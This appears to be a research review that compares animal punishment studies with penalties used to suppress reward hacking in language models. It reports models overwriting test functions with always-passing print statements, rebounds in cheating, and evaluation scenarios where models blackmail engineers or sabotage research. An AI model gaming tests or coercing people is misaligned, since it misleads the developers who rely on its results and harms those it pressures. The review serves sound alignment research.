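All of these measures are weakest on problems the model can't solve, where q is zero and honest work earns only the 0.5 for a program that runs. On these problems, halving the success rate of cheats still leaves a break-even penalty of about 1.9, and making other problems easier doesn't help. Another option is to reward the model for admitting that it has failed, so that an honest response can earn more than a wrong program on these problems too.

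## What the punisher signals and what happens when it stops

The reward for a punished response also affects what the punisher comes to signal. If shocks come only while pecking earns food, a pigeon can use the shock as a sign that food is available, as it could use a colored light. Azrin and Holz called this the discriminative property of punishment. They distinguished it from the aversive property, which is the unpleasantness of the shock. The two properties can affect responding in the same direction or in opposite directions.

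### Shock as a signal for food

In 1961 Holz and Azrin gave pigeons some sessions in which pecks brought both food and shock, and others in which pecks brought neither. The birds began to peck faster in the sessions with shock. Even after the food stopped altogether, introducing the shock made them peck more, so the shock was no longer a punisher by Azrin and Holz's definition.

To separate shock's effect as a signal from its aversive effect, Holz and Azrin (1962), in *Interactions Between the Discriminative and Aversive Properties of Punishment*, compared it with a harmless stimulus that also followed pecks. Mild shock and the harmless stimulus controlled pecking in much the same way. When a stronger shock accompanied food, it lost some of its effect as a signal because it also gave the birds a reason not to peck. When it accompanied periods without food, it worked better than the harmless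 stimulus because the shock and the lack of food both gave the birds a reason to stop.

A shock can also raise responding when the animal doesn't need it to find out whether food is available. Davidson trained two rats to press a lever for food on a variable-interval schedule that stayed the same throughout. While a clicker sounded, each press that earned food also brought a shock. Weak shocks made little difference and strong ones suppressed pressing, but at intermediate strengths both rats pressed faster than they did without shock. Davidson attributed this increase to the shock having become a reward through its pairing with food.

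The same reversal can occur in people. In a 1966 experiment, patients in a mental hospital shifted away from a response that produced a noise. After the experimenters paired the noise with rewards, the patients responded to produce it. The noise also reinforced a new response that earned nothing else.

These results support Azrin and Holz's advice to keep the punisher from becoming associated with reinforcement. A parent who always comforts a child after a scolding may be teaching the child that a scolding leads to comfort. Counterconditioning occurs when the shock comes before the reward, and Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues note that the effects differ when the reward comes first.

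The 1962 experiment also supports the advice to make the punisher a signal that reinforcement has stopped. The drawback is that the birds' pecking increased greatly when a shock that had signaled "no food" ended. Pecking did not increase after the harmless stimulus that had signaled the same thing, so the signal alone can't explain the increase. The increase also did not depend on how strong the shock had been, at least within the range Holz and Azrin studied.

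### The setting as a signal for shock

A light, a room or a person can signal that punishment is in force. The punisher itself can also be the signal, in which case an animal responds as usual until the first shock and then stops. A child who takes a teacher's presence as the signal behaves from the moment the teacher walks in, while a child who relies on the punishment itself has to misbehave and be punished again on each occasion.

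*Stimulus Control of Punishment Effects* (Doughty, Doughty and colleagues, 2007) describes a 1975 experiment by Weisman in which pigeons pecked a green key for food. When a white line appeared on the key, every peck also brought a shock. Weisman then showed the line without shock, and separately gave shocks on the plain green key. When the line appeared without shock, the birds pecked slowly at first but soon pecked at a high rate. On the plain green key, they slowed down only after the first shock, which shows that they were responding to the shock and largely ignoring the line.

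The other example is Azrin's 1956 experiment with orange and blue lights. When shocks depended on pecking, the birds almost immediately stopped pecking under the orange light, where shocks occurred. Under the blue light, they pecked as much as before or slightly more. They still didn't peck under the orange light for several sessions after the shocks ended. Since the shocks could no longer serve as a cue, the orange light must have been keeping them from pecking.

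Such clear results are rare. Doughty and colleagues reviewed 67 experiments and found five that clearly showed control by the setting and seven that clearly showed control by the punisher. The other 55 were ambiguous. In many of them, the experimenters punished every response and reported only the overall response rate, which barely distinguishes a rat that stops after one shocked press from a rat that never presses. In many, they also did not check whether the setting had simply made the animal afraid.

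None of the five clear cases of control by the setting involved people. Some members of Doughty's group had found such control in their own experiments with people, but only when the punisher came after a delay and the participants had received instructions. Doughty and colleagues concluded only that few experimenters had tested properly for control by the setting, not that it is unusual.

When an animal distinguishes between settings, suppressing a response in one can increase it in another. Powell (1971), in *Some Effects of Punishment Shock Intensity upon Discriminative Responding*, trained three pigeons with two alternating cues. Pecks earned food under only one of them, and the birds learned to peck almost exclusively under that cue. Powell then gave a shock for every tenth peck under the food cue. The birds pecked less under the food cue as the shocks got stronger. Under the other cue,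 where Powell gave no shocks, pecking rose at intermediate shock strengths and fell back to a low level when the shock was severe.

The extra pecks earned no food, so the birds gained nothing by moving their pecking to the safe periods. The gradual increase in shock strength doesn't explain the result either, because two of the birds behaved similarly when sessions with and without punishment alternated irregularly. A severe shock may have made the birds wary of pecking in general, but the experiment was not designed to test that.

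### A child who stopped only where she was punished

Suppression limited to one setting is a serious problem in treatment. *Effectiveness of Several Suppression Procedures in Eliminating a High-Probability Response* (Ribes-Iñesta and Guzmán, 1974) describes the treatment of a fourteen-year-old girl with severe brain damage who put leaves, insects and other objects in her mouth and had almost suffocated several times.

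In a clinic room, the experimenters first responded by shouting "No!", taking the object away and putting her in a dark room for a minute. The behavior fell from 0.4 times a minute to zero over seven 15-minute sessions. The experimenters then gradually lengthened the sessions until she went two hours without taking anything. But when they left the room and watched through a one-way mirror, she started again.

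They next used a brief shock to the ankle. With an experimenter present, she stopped choosing inedible objects within three shocks. She did not choose one again in 90 sessions of 15 trials each, even though the experimenters had disconnected the electrodes. But when she was alone in the room, she took about four objects in ten minutes, which those sessions alone would not have revealed.

The experimenters then gave shocks while she was alone, and by the third session she took only one object in ten minutes. When they stopped the shocks for two sessions, the behavior rose slightly above its original level. They resumed the shocks and also gave her food for each minute without an object, and she took one object in seven sessions. When they stopped the shocks but kept giving the food, the behavior rose far above its original level, so rewarding her for refraining was not enough by itself to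 suppress it.

Slaps had a more lasting effect in the clinic. After 17 sessions in which an experimenter entered the room and slapped her for taking an object, she took none in three further sessions without slaps. But the experimenters still had to punish her at home, twelve times on the first day and once on the seventh. Ribes-Iñesta and Guzmán concluded that the behavior has to be punished in every setting where it should stop. The study gave one person the treatments in sequence, so the differences between the punishers may partly reflect their order.

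### Recovery during punishment and after it

Some recovery happens while the punisher is still in force, typically when the punisher is weak. Rachlin (1966) studied this in pigeons in *Recovery of responses during mild punishment*. Recovery becomes less complete as the shock gets stronger, as in the four stages Solomon described.

Azrin and Holz wrote in 1966 that responses recover faster after punishment ends if every response had been punished, rather than only some. The likely reason is that the change is easier to notice. A pigeon that was shocked for every peck can discover with a single peck that the shocks have stopped, while one that was shocked for every hundredth peck has to peck many times before it can tell. Continuous punishment suppresses a response more while it lasts, but the suppression may fade sooner afterwards.

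The rate can also rise above its original level for a time, as it did in the girl's case. Azrin, Holz and Hake saw such an increase in pigeons after fixed-ratio punishment, and earlier experimenters had seen it after continuous punishment. The animal may want rewards more because it missed some during punishment, but this doesn't easily explain the increase Holz and Azrin observed in 1962, which followed periods when no food was available anyway.

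### What recovery says about punishment

Estes's rats pressed more after the shocks ended, either because punishment had only hidden the response or, as Azrin and Holz suggested, because the shock had signaled the absence of food. *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment* reports an experiment that tested the two explanations with three groups of rats. All pressed a lever for food in the first phase and got no food in the other three. The groups differed in when pressing brought shocks:

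| Group | Phase 1 (food) | Phase 2 (no food) | Phase 3 (no food) | Phase 4 (no food) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | shock | shock | none | none |
| B | shock | none | shock | none |
| C | none | shock | none | none |

Group C had the same order of events as Estes's rats. For this group, shock had occurred only without food, so it could signal that food was unavailable. Under both explanations, these rats should have pressed more when the shock ended. Groups A and B had received food and shock together, so shock could hardly signal the absence of food. When the shock returned in phase 3, the rats in group B should have pressed more if they responded to it as a signal, and less if they responded to its unpleasantness.

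The experiment produced some evidence that shock worked as a signal in group C, as Azrin and Holz had suggested. Pressing otherwise fell when shocks began and rose when they ended, and these changes appeared to come from the unpleasantness of the shock. The signal therefore explains part of Estes's result, but probably a small part.

Responding recovers less after severe punishment, which Estes had already seen as a difficulty for explanations based on signals. If pressing returned because the situation again resembled the original training, it should recover more after stronger shocks, because removing them is a bigger change.

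Responding depends on the consequences in force, so its recovery after punishment stops doesn't show that punishment is weak. When food stops, a rat gradually stops pressing the lever, but nobody concludes that food is a weak reinforcer. *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment* argues that psychologists saw an asymmetry between reinforcement and punishment only because they assumed that reinforcement strengthens a response directly and lastingly. Without that assumption, the return of a response after punishment resembles its decline after reinforcement. Estes held a similar view by 1967, writing that reward and punishment have essentially symmetrical effects.

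This argument is convincing for ordinary recovery, but it doesn't fully explain two other results. Severely punished animals sometimes never resume the response, possibly because they can't discover that the shocks have ended without responding. The temporary rise above the original rate is harder to explain, since an animal that merely adjusted to the new consequences would return to its old rate and stay there.

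### When a penalty ends

A penalty on a language model can stop in two ways. The developer can remove the monitor while training continues and cheating still earns reward, or training can end and people can use the model with its weights frozen. Only the first case resembles the animal experiments.

If the developer removes the monitor during training, the cheat's advantage in the earlier example with sixteen programs immediately returns from −0.58 to +1.48. The earlier penalties then influence the model's behavior only through the changes they made to its weights. If the model still cheats occasionally, training will make cheating more common again.

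Once the penalty stops, cheating would probably return slowly at first. In Rad and colleagues' simplified equation, the share of cheats grows about 640 times more slowly at 1 percent than at 50 percent, if the difference in advantage is the same. If the model has stopped cheating completely, there is no cheating to reward. The calculation gives no reason to expect cheating to rise above the level it would have reached without any penalty.

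Once the weights are frozen, ending the penalty doesn't change the model's behavior, because the penalty was never part of its input. Given the same prompt and sampling settings, the millionth answer is as likely to contain a cheat as the first. The behavior can still change with the prompt, so the risk after training comes from new situations.

This also means that only one of the two cues in Doughty and colleagues' review, the setting, has a counterpart in language model training. The model can't use the punisher as a cue, but its setting is the prompt and any other text in its context, which it can use.

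### A rebound without a penalty

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed reward hacking that declined and then returned. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode problems with the same rewards that Wong and colleagues used. The models could again replace the test function. Five runs of each model went through the same three stages:

- In about the first ten steps, many programs replaced the tests. Most of these attempts failed, because the new tests still contained checks that the model's own solution could not pass.
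- From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- After about step 25, they replaced the tests again, this time with simple print statements that always passed. Successful cheating soon dominated.

These runs had no penalty, so removing one can't have caused the cheating to return. Cheating had declined because it was failing and so scored worse than correct programs. It returned when a version appeared that worked.

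Wu and Tang suspected that cheating returned because honest work earned too little reward, and tested this in two ways. First, they used easier problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving these honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer, returned to cheating. Second, they limited how many of the 256 programs per step could influence the update as correct solutions, lowering the limit from 50 to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner cheating came back in both models. This is good evidence for their explanation, because only the reward available for honest work had changed.

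They also suggest that the period of honest attempts taught the models what a passing program looks like, which made them better at cheating. A simpler possibility is that a few programs with print statements appeared by chance and training reinforced them. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

In separate runs, Wu and Tang tried to prevent cheating by lowering the rewards of suspicious programs. They compared the model's internal activity on pairs of sentences, one about taking a shortcut and the other about doing the job properly. They used the average difference as a "shortcut" direction and penalized programs for which the model's activity pointed further in that direction than the group average. One version subtracted an amount from the reward, and another reduced the reward in proportion to its size. They also tried a penalty based on a separate language model's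 verdict.

After training, they tested the models on new problems. They measured cheating with the loophole open and correct solutions with it closed:

| Training | Phi-4-mini: cheats | Phi-4-mini: solves | Llama: cheats | Llama: solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole, no penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Loophole, subtracted penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Loophole, penalty from a separate model | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
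| Loophole, proportional penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The difference between the two shortcut penalties fits the break-even idea. At Wu and Tang's setting, if a successful cheat's shortcut score is one standard deviation above its group's average, the subtracted penalty lowers its reward from 3.5 to 1.5, which is still more than the 0.5 for a failed honest program. The proportional penalty lowers it to about −1.6. At half that setting, the proportional penalty would leave the cheat with about 0.9, and Phi-4-mini still cheated 84 percent of the time in that condition.

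The final test applied no penalties, and the models still cheated much less than those trained without them, as one would expect with frozen weights. Wu and Tang did not remove a penalty and continue training with the loophole open, so we can learn little from their rebound about recovery after punishment. Cheating can also return while a penalty continues. In *HACKTRACE* (2026), it rose to 46 percent of passing programs under one penalty but stayed low under some others.

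### Situations unlike the training

If the prompt is the setting, a developer needs to know how far suppression extends beyond the prompts used in training. The best recent evidence comes mostly from methods other than penalties. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of models made by the AI company Anthropic. Each test put a model in a fictional situation where it could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging a competitor's research.

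They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples closely resembling the tests, each showing an assistant declining to act unethically. The model learned by imitating the examples, with no penalties. Its rate of misbehavior on the tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on nearly three times as much of this material lowered it to about 1 percent.

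Kutasov and colleagues then trained on examples less similar to the tests, in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The assistant makes no decision of its own and takes no action. This training did as well on the tests as training on the largest set of test-like examples, with about a twenty-eighth as much text.

The two kinds of training differed more on a separate audit of misbehavior across a much wider range of situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall score. Training on cases like the tests improved the test score but did not reduce misbehavior on the held-out audit measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's released models, had been trained on such cases and almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than later models trained with the newer methods.

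A good score on familiar tests can hide a problem that remains elsewhere, as the 90 perfect sessions with an experimenter in the room did. But the cause may differ, because the girl had learned where punishment occurred, while the model may not have learned anything that applied to the new situations.

Kutasov and colleagues mostly used imitation because it made experiments faster, but they report that reinforcement learning on the same prompts had similar effects. Penalties alone probably wouldn't generalize better, because a penalty marks an output as bad without giving a reason, much like the examples in which the assistant declined without explaining why. Nobody has yet compared the two directly.

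Reinforcement learning experiments by Kutasov and colleagues also suggest that varied training prompts help. Most of the training conversations contained a harmful request and few or no other instructions. When the researchers added more varied instructions and descriptions of software tools, which the model never needed, its behavior on the ethical tests improved faster. Ribes-Iñesta and Guzmán had recommended punishing a behavior in every setting where it should stop. A developer can't cover every prompt, but more varied training prompts seem to make the result less dependent on any one kind of prompt.

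Documents can also affect how widely training generalizes. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about the principles Anthropic wants its models to follow and stories about AI systems that behave well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, and improvements of this kind persisted through later reinforcement learning. However, that later training targeted harmless behavior and did not reward the misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking when training rewards it.

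*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) also used documents and no penalties. It found that two models given identical later training could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave. How a model generalizes from a correction therefore depends partly on what it learned before.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a more optimistic result. AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception and flattery. The agents could choose their own methods and data, so this was not a test of penalties either. The best methods reduced all ten problems and worked on a test the agents had not trained for, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the additional tests measured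 the same kind of misbehavior the training had targeted, which is a smaller change than going from blackmail tests to a general audit.

Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape the character of the company's models often change their behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey is describing alignment training in general, not penalties in particular.
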